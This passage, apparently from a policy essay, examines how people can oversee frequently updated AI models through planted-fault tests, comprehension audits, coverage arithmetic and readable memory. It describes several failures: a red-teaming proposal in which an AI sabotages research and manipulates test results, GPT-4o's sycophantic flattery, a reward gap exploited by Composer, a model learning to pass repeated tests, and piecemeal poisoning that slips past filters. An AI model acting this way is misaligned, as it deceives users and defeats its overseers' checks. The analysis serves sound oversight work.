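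The hit rate also can't be interpreted without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who flags everything catches every planted flaw. Buser's data contain no usable false alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. Some airport systems insert complete images of prepared bags, including harmless ones, so they can measure both rates. The equivalent for model updates would be to mix in material that several people have already examined at length and judged good.

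### Planting faults in model updates

People can only plant faults they have thought of. In Becker's experiments, known targets of one kind didn't help people find another kind. Similarly, a high score on planted factual errors would be little evidence that a reviewer can notice a model becoming more flattering. It helps to have people outside the review team devise the planted faults, and to keep adding faults from real incidents.

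Chan and colleagues propose a broader test, oversight red-teaming, that could produce less predictable faults. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage the company's research, for instance by manipulating test results, and measure what percentage of the attempts its oversight catches. The test would run in an isolated copy of the company's systems, which makes it safer but less realistic. It also would not show whether the AI system would attempt sabotage without instructions. Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal mainly tests automated oversight. A developer could address this by recording separately what the automatic screens caught and what people caught.

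Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted updates by their appearance. About one in six planted airport images has a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the objects around it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images to measure the effect. They estimate that without the alignment flaws, the miss rate at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Planted updates could be much easier to spot, because they might all share a flaw such as a missing log file or an unusual timestamp. Before using a set of planted updates, an organisation could ask someone to try to pick them out by appearance alone.

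Planting faults also makes them more common, which changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. If 1% of training examples are bad and the organisation adds enough plants to bring the total to 6%, reviewers meet faults six times as often. Because of the low-prevalence effect, they may miss more once the planting stops, so the measured hit rate applies only while it continues. Buser and colleagues also mention the risk that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted threat. If a reviewer flags an example that was not planted, somebody has to investigate it as a possible real fault.

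A plant must never reach training, even if a reviewer approves it. The safest method is to insert it only into the reviewer's copy and have the training program read from a separate store. Anthropic did something similar when it swapped the text of a permission prompt without running the dangerous command. As a backup, the training program can compare each batch with a list of all plants and stop if it finds a match. If the plant is a whole faulty checkpoint, the deployment system should block it from loading, even if a reviewer approved it.

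### Comprehension audits

A reviewer might catch most planted faults and still be unable to explain what an approved update changed. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study based partly on interviews with software developers, uses the term "comprehension debt" for code that people accept before they can explain or safely modify it. Some developers knowingly accepted such code because they were under pressure to deliver.

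Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to detect this in AI companies. Independent auditors choose and study a piece of research, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, then question the people responsible for it. These include whoever directed the work and accepted its results, even if AI did nearly all of it. Each important aspect needs at least one person who can answer questions about it. Those being questioned get short notice of the meeting, which might last 90 minutes. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to produce answers.

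The auditors expect different depths of understanding for different subjects:

| Depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the process that the team followed |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | What happens inside the model, and the root causes of its behaviour |

For the last row, nobody has to know more than the field as a whole does.

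The auditors judge whether people understood the work when they approved it, so they also look at records from that time. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap is enough to fail. A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing a less important gap. After a failure, the team must pause development, and the company must hold back every release that depends on the work, including internal ones, until the auditors have verified a remedy. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must roll back the affected releases. The company may not discipline individuals for a failed audit, because people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

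Auditors could detect widespread problems with a modest number of random audits. If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. These figures assume that an audit never passes a team that doesn't understand its work, which is optimistic.

No AI company has tried this proposal yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. At roughly 45 auditor hours per audit, auditors could only ever examine a small sample of frequent updates. The prospect of an audit might still improve the reviews that aren't audited. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

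### Auditing an update that nobody wrote

An update that a training process builds from user feedback has no human author. The audit could still apply to whoever designed the reward and the filters and whoever accepted the result. This is an inference, because Bodkin and colleagues designed the audit for research projects.

Auditing the training process would probably be useful. An auditor who asked Cursor's engineers what happened to examples with invalid commands might have exposed the missing penalty early. But the process may stay the same for hundreds of updates, so a team could pass this part of the audit without having looked at any of those updates.

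An auditor would therefore also have to pick a recent update and ask the person who approved it which test scores fell, why that was acceptable, and which users the data came from. Anyone who approves several updates a day will soon forget these details, so the auditor would have to ask within a day or two or rely on notes made at the time of approval. Even perfect answers would leave a large gap, because the most important question about an update is often why it changed the model's behaviour, and the audit requires the least depth on that question.

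A failed audit would also be more disruptive than in ordinary research. When each checkpoint builds on the one before, the developer would have to return to a checkpoint from before the failed update and lose all the useful corrections made since. This would put considerable pressure on the auditors to find a reason to pass the update.

### Results that should change the process

Measurements are of little use if nobody has decided what to do about a bad result. Bodkin and colleagues criticise Chan's metrics for not including a level at which automation becomes excessive. No research gives such a level for model updates either, so an organisation has to choose its own based on the harm a missed fault could do.

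Suppose an organization requires reviewers to catch at least half of the planted faults, with a false alarm rate of no more than 10%, and plants 50 faults per quarter. If reviewers catch 32 or more, the whole 95% confidence interval for their catch rate lies above 50%, and they have met that part of the standard. If they catch 18 or fewer, the whole interval lies below 50%. Any result in between calls for more planted faults, and preferably for fewer updates until the results are in.

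If reviewers score low, the organisation can find out what to change by testing them again on a similar set of planted flaws, with no time limit and early in a quiet week.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch far more faults with unlimited time | Fewer updates or more reviewers |
| Approvals often take less than the minimum reading time, and the queue needs more hours than the reviewers have | Fewer updates or more reviewers |
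| Reviewers miss just as many faults with unlimited time | Better tests, clearer evidence or reviewers with other expertise |
| Reviewers remain below the standard after these changes, or cannot explain the updates they approved | Stop claiming that a person reviewed the updates |

When reviewers have too little time, reducing the number of updates works immediately, while new reviewers must first be trained and tested on planted faults. A plan to hire more reviewers later is therefore not a good reason to keep the current pace of updates.

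A developer that drops the claim can still have people look at updates. It could state instead that automatic tests passed and that a person read 60 of the 8,000 training examples. Customers and regulators could then judge whether that was enough. The organisation should commit to its thresholds before it sees any results, because a team that has just caught 17 of 50 planted faults, with a release waiting, will easily persuade itself that a third is enough.

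## Matching review to the rate of updates: weekly, daily, five-hourly and per interaction

A review team can pay close attention for only a limited number of hours, so the more updates it gets, the less of each one it can examine. But having plenty of time doesn't guarantee a good decision. In April 2025, OpenAI released a bad update to its GPT-4o model even though some of its testers had noticed something was wrong.

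### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The April update combined several changes that had looked useful separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had kept the model from flattering people. The updated model tried too hard to please people, which AI researchers call sycophancy. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

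Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and had in-house experts spend a long time talking to the model. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, which compared how they responded to two versions. The test scores generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company gave the good results more weight than the experts' vague impression and released the update.

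Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation because these updates were rare. The experts raised a doubt but had no number to compare with the A/B results. The A/B test was also less independent than it looked, because it and the new reward both measured whether users were pleased. It was therefore poorly suited to exposing a model that pleased them too much.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the model's behavior was clearly a problem. To limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt that night (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

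OpenAI then changed its process to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also said that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

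Giving testers' impressions more weight makes sense, but it only works if testers have had time to form them. That is feasible with five updates a year but would be much harder with five a day.

### Models that change within hours

Cursor updates Composer as often as every five hours so that it can train each update on people's reactions to the current checkpoint. Reactions to an older checkpoint describe behaviour that may since have changed.

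If a reviewer holds each checkpoint for a day and training waits for the decision, Cursor makes one update in the time it could have made nearly five. If training continues during the review, new checkpoints are trained on reactions to an old one, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that learning from real use has a built-in safeguard. A model that cheats in a simulated exercise just gets a higher score, but real users trying to get work done will notice and complain. Cursor's own experience offers some support for this. Monitoring caught Composer's habit of asking questions instead of making risky edits, though Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor discovered the invalid commands.

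The GPT-4o update shows where the safeguard can fail, since users were content with behaviour that was bad for them. In Cursor's A/B test of its improved Composer, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, which is fairly hard to achieve just by making the model more agreeable. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, but greater agreeableness alone might explain that drop.

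Two other systems change even faster. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step. Yandex Music's Sona, which chooses songs, gets new weights every ten minutes. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) gives 45 minutes as the typical delay between a listener's action and an updated model. Sona is a recommender, so a bad update is more likely to result in a poor song choice than in dangerous advice, but it shows that a model serving real customers can be updated 144 times a day.

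It is less clear whether any general chatbot learns this way. Elon Musk's company xAI, also called SpaceXAI, launched a test version of Grok 4.20 in February 2026 with a "rapid learning" architecture, according to The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model*. Musk planned small weekly updates, according to the Russian news site iGuides (*Вышла новая версия Grok. Ответы теперь составляют четыре нейросети!*). The company had not fully disclosed how the model improved, so these updates may have been ordinary retraining on a short schedule.

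Grok's numbered releases came further apart. Version 4.6 appeared on 12 August 2026, and BriefTea's *Grok 4.7 lands after two months of Musk teasing* dates version 4.7 to 21 September. The gap of about six weeks doesn't mean people read the training data, though it would leave time for them to read a great deal. For one stage of Grok 4.6's training, an older model generated the examples and "model-based checks" filtered out the bad ones, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026).

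### Calculating review coverage

Review coverage, the share of the proposed material that a person reads, depends on how much time the reviewers have:

coverage = reviewer hours available ÷ reviewer hours needed

A result above 1 means that the reviewers can read everything and have time left over.

A hypothetical developer's updates each contain 1,000 training examples. Each example takes two minutes to read, so one update takes 33.3 hours. The developer has ten reviewers who can each read attentively for four hours a day, which gives 40 hours a day, or 200 in a working week. Updating every five hours produces an average of 4.8 updates a day, which take 160 hours to read.

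The share of bad examples that reviewers catch is coverage (capped at 100%) multiplied by the hit rate. The last two columns below use a good hit rate of 80% and, again only as an illustration, the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers.

| Updates | Hours needed | Hours available | Coverage | Bad examples caught, 80% hit rate | Bad examples caught, 13.6% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 33.3 a week | 200 a week | 6 times the need | 80% | 13.6% |
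| Daily | 33.3 a day | 40 a day | 1.2 times the need | 80% | 13.6% |
| Every five hours | 160 a day | 40 a day | 25% | 20% | 3.4% |
| Every ten minutes | 4,800 a day | 40 a day | 0.83% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| One million a day, one example each | 33,333 a day | 40 a day | 0.12% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The developer would need 8,333 reviewers to read everything in the last row. It would need only 40 for updates every five hours, and a large company could afford that many.

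The example assumes that all updates are the same size except those in the last row, so more frequent updates also mean more data. If the developer instead split 1,000 examples a day among 4.8 updates, coverage would still be 1.2, because splitting adds decisions and deadlines without changing how much there is to read.

Real systems learn from far more than 1,000 examples. A billion tokens is roughly 750 million words of English. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 50,000 hours to read them, and the ten reviewers would need 1,250 working days. If Composer learned from just one billion tokens every five hours, the ten reviewers could read about 0.017% of them. Much of this text is probably code that the model processed several times, so there may be much less new material. Even if nine-tenths of the text were repetition, the reviewers could read less than 0.2% of what remained.

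### Changing the assumptions

Coverage is quite sensitive to reading time. If each example is a coding session that takes five minutes to read, the daily figure drops from 1.2 to 0.48 and the five-hourly figure from 25% to 10%. Coverage also falls if a developer updates every day but reviews only on weekdays, which lowers the daily figure from 1.2 to 0.86.

Investigating false alarms also takes time. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 7% of good examples and each flag takes ten minutes to follow up. The average example then takes about 2.7 minutes instead of two. Coverage of daily updates falls to 89%, so the team that seemed to have a little time to spare can no longer finish.

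Reading faster raises coverage but probably lowers the hit rate. At 30 seconds per example, the ten reviewers could read every example in the five-hourly updates. They would catch more bad examples than careful readers of a quarter of the data if their hit rate stayed above 20%, or about 36% once the follow-up of false alarms is included. Skimming could therefore work better for obvious faults, such as a password in a conversation, and worse for faults that take thought to spot. The developer could check this by planting faults and testing both speeds.

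As with random samples, a team that catches only 20% of bad examples may still detect a bad update if the fault is widespread.

### What a person can do at each rate

With weekly updates, the ten reviewers could spend 12 minutes on every example, or read each one carefully in less time and use the rest of the week to test the new checkpoint. They could also delay an update by a day without disrupting the next. Weekly is the only rate in this scenario at which the developer could truthfully say that people had read all the data and examined the result. At Cursor's volume, even a week would not be enough time to do this.

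Daily updates leave the same team 6.7 spare hours a day among ten people, about 40 minutes each. One reviewer's absence removes four of those hours, and two absences use up all of them. The team would do better to plan on reading only part of the data and to reserve some time for testing the checkpoint. Otherwise reviewers will drop the testing first on a busy day, even though it is the work most likely to reveal an effect that nobody can see in the data.

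At five-hour intervals, people can read a sample and decide whether to approve each update based on the test results. If a proper look at the results takes half an hour, the decisions take 2.4 hours a day. That is easily manageable, but some of the decisions fall in the middle of the night, so the developer can either run a night shift or leave the old checkpoint in service until morning.

The greater difficulty is that the team would make about 1,750 decisions a year. If 1% of updates were bad, about 17 of those decisions should be rejections, and most of the other updates would look much alike. These conditions strongly encourage habituation. A standing approval with firm limits, plus a thorough weekly examination, would probably use the reviewers' attention better than asking them to sign off every five hours.

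The ten reviewers would have time for 80 half-hour decisions a day, or one every 18 minutes around the clock. A system that updates every ten minutes, as Sona does, would produce more updates than they could review, even if they only looked at test results.

When every interaction changes the model, people cannot realistically approve each change beforehand. They can set limits and examine the exceptions, if there are few of them. In the example, the team can review only 0.12% of a million daily updates, or 1,200, so the automatic screen can usefully flag no more than that. If it flags 1%, the team gets 10,000 updates a day and needs 333 hours to read them.

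People can also review the rule that turns reactions into rewards, which shapes every update that follows. Jain gives a simplified version of Tab's rule. Suppose the company wants the model to show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

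0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will stay silent below that level. A reviewer can check this in a few minutes, and the check stays valid until someone changes the rule. A change to the rule deserves much more attention than any single update. But a sensible-looking rule can have a gap that shows up only in the model's behaviour, as Cursor's rule for Composer did.

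### Personal models

The calculations so far are for one model that serves everybody. A developer could instead let each customer's copy learn separately. In her conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan (2025) offered two hypothetical scenarios. In one, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. In the other, half of all adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

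The first scenario would produce 720,000 updates a day. At two minutes each, reading them would take 24,000 hours, or 6,000 reviewers if each can read attentively for four hours a day. If each company reviewed its own updates, it would have 1,440 a day, which would take 48 hours to read and require 12 reviewers. A company with a few hundred thousand employees could manage that, but it might not think the review worthwhile.

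The user may be the only realistic reviewer of a personal assistant's updates. Nobody else knows whether a meeting has moved, and most people wouldn't want the developer's staff to read the conversations behind an update. Minji Park, a doctoral student in South Korea, argues on similar grounds that the person who knows a fact has changed should correct it. In *Interview with Minji Park* (Smith, 2026), she describes Transfiver, a system in which the user can open and edit the same stored entries that the model reads.

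Park's team tested the system on 44 cases in which a user had stated a fact and later replaced it. One method deleted the outdated line from the text the model received for its next answer, and the other withdrew it from the stored memory. Both were equally accurate at first, but on the following turn the deleted line had come back in 31 of the 44 cases and the withdrawn line in none. An assistant's "forget this" button could appear to work but have no lasting effect.

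Correcting the memory did not guarantee a correct answer either. Straight after the correction, the three models tested answered 66% to 70% of the cases correctly. The models were small and the cases came from a benchmark rather than live users, so current assistants may do better.

Users are good at reviewing facts about themselves, and someone whose assistant proposes 20 short memory changes a day could read them all in a few minutes. They may not keep doing this for long, judging by how many Claude Code users wrote broad rules to stop its permission prompts. The assistant could save routine changes without asking and request approval only when a mistake would matter, such as for a new allergy or a change to who may see the user's calendar.

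Users make much worse reviewers of behaviour. A person whose assistant starts agreeing with everything they say may well consider it an improvement, as the people in OpenAI's A/B test apparently did. Others will deliberately teach their copy to stop refusing dangerous requests and then approve the result. The online essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that a malicious user could feed a learning model harmful material one piece at a time, which is harder for filters to detect than a whole dataset submitted at once. The user therefore can't be the only check on changes that could hurt other people.

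The developer can do some of this review without reading anyone's conversations. It can ask a random sample of personal copies the same test questions and compare their answers with the original model's. If many copies have become more flattering, the learning method is probably at fault, and the developer can correct it for everyone. It can also limit how much any copy can differ from the original and give users a simple way to reset theirs. A reset deletes useful learning along with the fault, so people will be reluctant to use it unless they can go back a week instead of to the beginning.

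### Slowing updates to the pace of review

Releasing fewer updates is one way to deal with low coverage. In the invented example, switching from five-hourly to daily updates of the same size would raise coverage from 25% to 100% without adding reviewers.

Faults take time to come to light, which is another reason to update less often, even if nobody reads the data. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem about three days after it began the rollout. In that time, a developer on a five-hour schedule would have released about 14 more checkpoints, each trained partly on the reactions of people who liked being flattered. The developer would then have had to discard them all or work out which were sound.

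The opposing view is that waiting for people sacrifices performance. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, should be continual. It objects to making a system depend on human intervention to decide when and how it is updated. A deployed system keeps receiving useful rewards, and to ignore them, it argues, "is to leave performance on the table indefinitely".

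"Indefinitely" is a fair criticism of a model that never learns from use, but less fair for one that learns a week late. How much a week's delay matters depends on what the model is used for. A song recommender that doesn't adjust to tracks skipped in the morning will annoy its listeners by the afternoon. Users of a general chatbot lose little if a slight improvement on tax questions arrives a few days later, and the possible harm from a bad update is much greater. The case for slowing updates is therefore strongest for general models with many users.

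Updating quickly may also become less valuable for coding agents. Composer currently gets most feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, so users will respond every few hours or less often, but with clearer feedback on a finished result. A developer that waits longer for feedback loses less by spending some of that time on review.

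One compromise is to release frequent checkpoints to volunteers and a reviewed checkpoint to everyone else each week. The volunteers' reactions would keep the training data current. But Jackson and colleagues say that the signal from users is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. If volunteers accounted for a tenth of all use, collecting the same batch would take ten times as long, which would cancel much of the gain in speed. Volunteers also tend to be enthusiasts, who may like changes that others would not.

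### Replacing reading with automated checks

Cursor leaves the decision to an automated gate, which can examine every checkpoint at any hour without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. People could read only a tiny fraction of data on Cursor's scale, so the realistic options are automated tests with some human sampling, or a much slower schedule.

However, an automated gate catches only problems that somebody has thought to test for. GPT-4o passed its tests partly because OpenAI had none for sycophancy. Automation therefore moves the human work to choosing the tests and looking for what they miss. Five experts are likely to contribute more by spending a day searching for behaviour that no test covers than by approving that day's test results.

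Cost also limits how often updates can be reviewed. Stephanie Chan considers current safety evaluations too expensive to repeat continually, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects regular audits of deployed checkpoints to take a lot of resources. A two-hour set of tests could check each of Composer's five-hourly checkpoints, but only one in twelve of Sona's versions. Frequently updated systems will need a short test for every update and a long one at intervals, with the last version that passed the long test kept ready to restore.

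Chan suggests metamorphic testing for models that keep changing. It checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since the last test. A tester could ask a chatbot the same question about a drug dose under two different names and compare the answers. Nobody has to update the correct answer each time the model learns something. But a model that gives everyone the same wrong dose would pass, and Chan notes that nobody had yet applied the technique to continual learning.

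A model that learns from its conversations can also learn from repeated tests, so it may get better at passing them without getting any safer. A developer can keep its own tests out of the training data fairly easily, but this is harder for outside evaluators. If they use ordinary accounts, their questions may end up in the next update unless they tell the developer which conversations to exclude, which reveals what they are testing.

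The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes to avoid part of this problem by looking inside the model. If researchers could identify, say, 50 features that produce refusals, a program could check that they were all still there after every batch of updates, and might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a model that isn't changing, and the Initiative acknowledges that tools for tracking these features as a model learns don't yet exist.

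### Restricting learning to readable memory

A developer could also keep the weights fixed and let the model learn only by writing notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that readable notes would make oversight much easier. A filter can examine what the model kept as well as what it was shown, and the developer can remove the notes if the model strays too far from the version that passed its tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly points out that a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

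Some companies already sell software with this kind of approval step. In PromptQL, a business data assistant, administrators approve or decline each proposed addition to their company's shared knowledge, or ask the person who suggested it to explain. PromptQL's *Baking it all in* says this keeps out conflicting opinions and one-off assumptions. That is plausible, but the vendor gives no figures on how many suggestions administrators receive or how many bad ones they stop.

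People can read notes but not weights, so readable memory mainly improves the hit rate and does less for coverage. Suppose each of the million daily updates in the earlier example is one note that takes ten seconds to read. Reading them all would take about 2,800 hours a day, so the ten reviewers could cover 1.4%. That is twelve times the earlier coverage but still nearly useless as a guarantee. The method works best when there are few notes, or when many people each read a small number that concern them, as PromptQL's administrators and the users of personal assistants could.

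Text also has disadvantages. It is easy to copy, so harmful instructions could spread from one agent to another without anyone stealing the model's weights. Notes may also be a poor substitute for practice. A model can look up a rule about a company's test orders, but it may not become a better programmer by rereading advice, so a developer that relied on notes alone could fall behind competitors that update weights.

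A developer can combine methods, since facts and preferences fit easily into notes but skills generally don't. It could save a correction as a note within minutes and change the weights only once a week or once a month, after people had examined the new checkpoint. Users would see most of their corrections take effect quickly, and reviewers would get the hardest kind of update at a rate they could handle.
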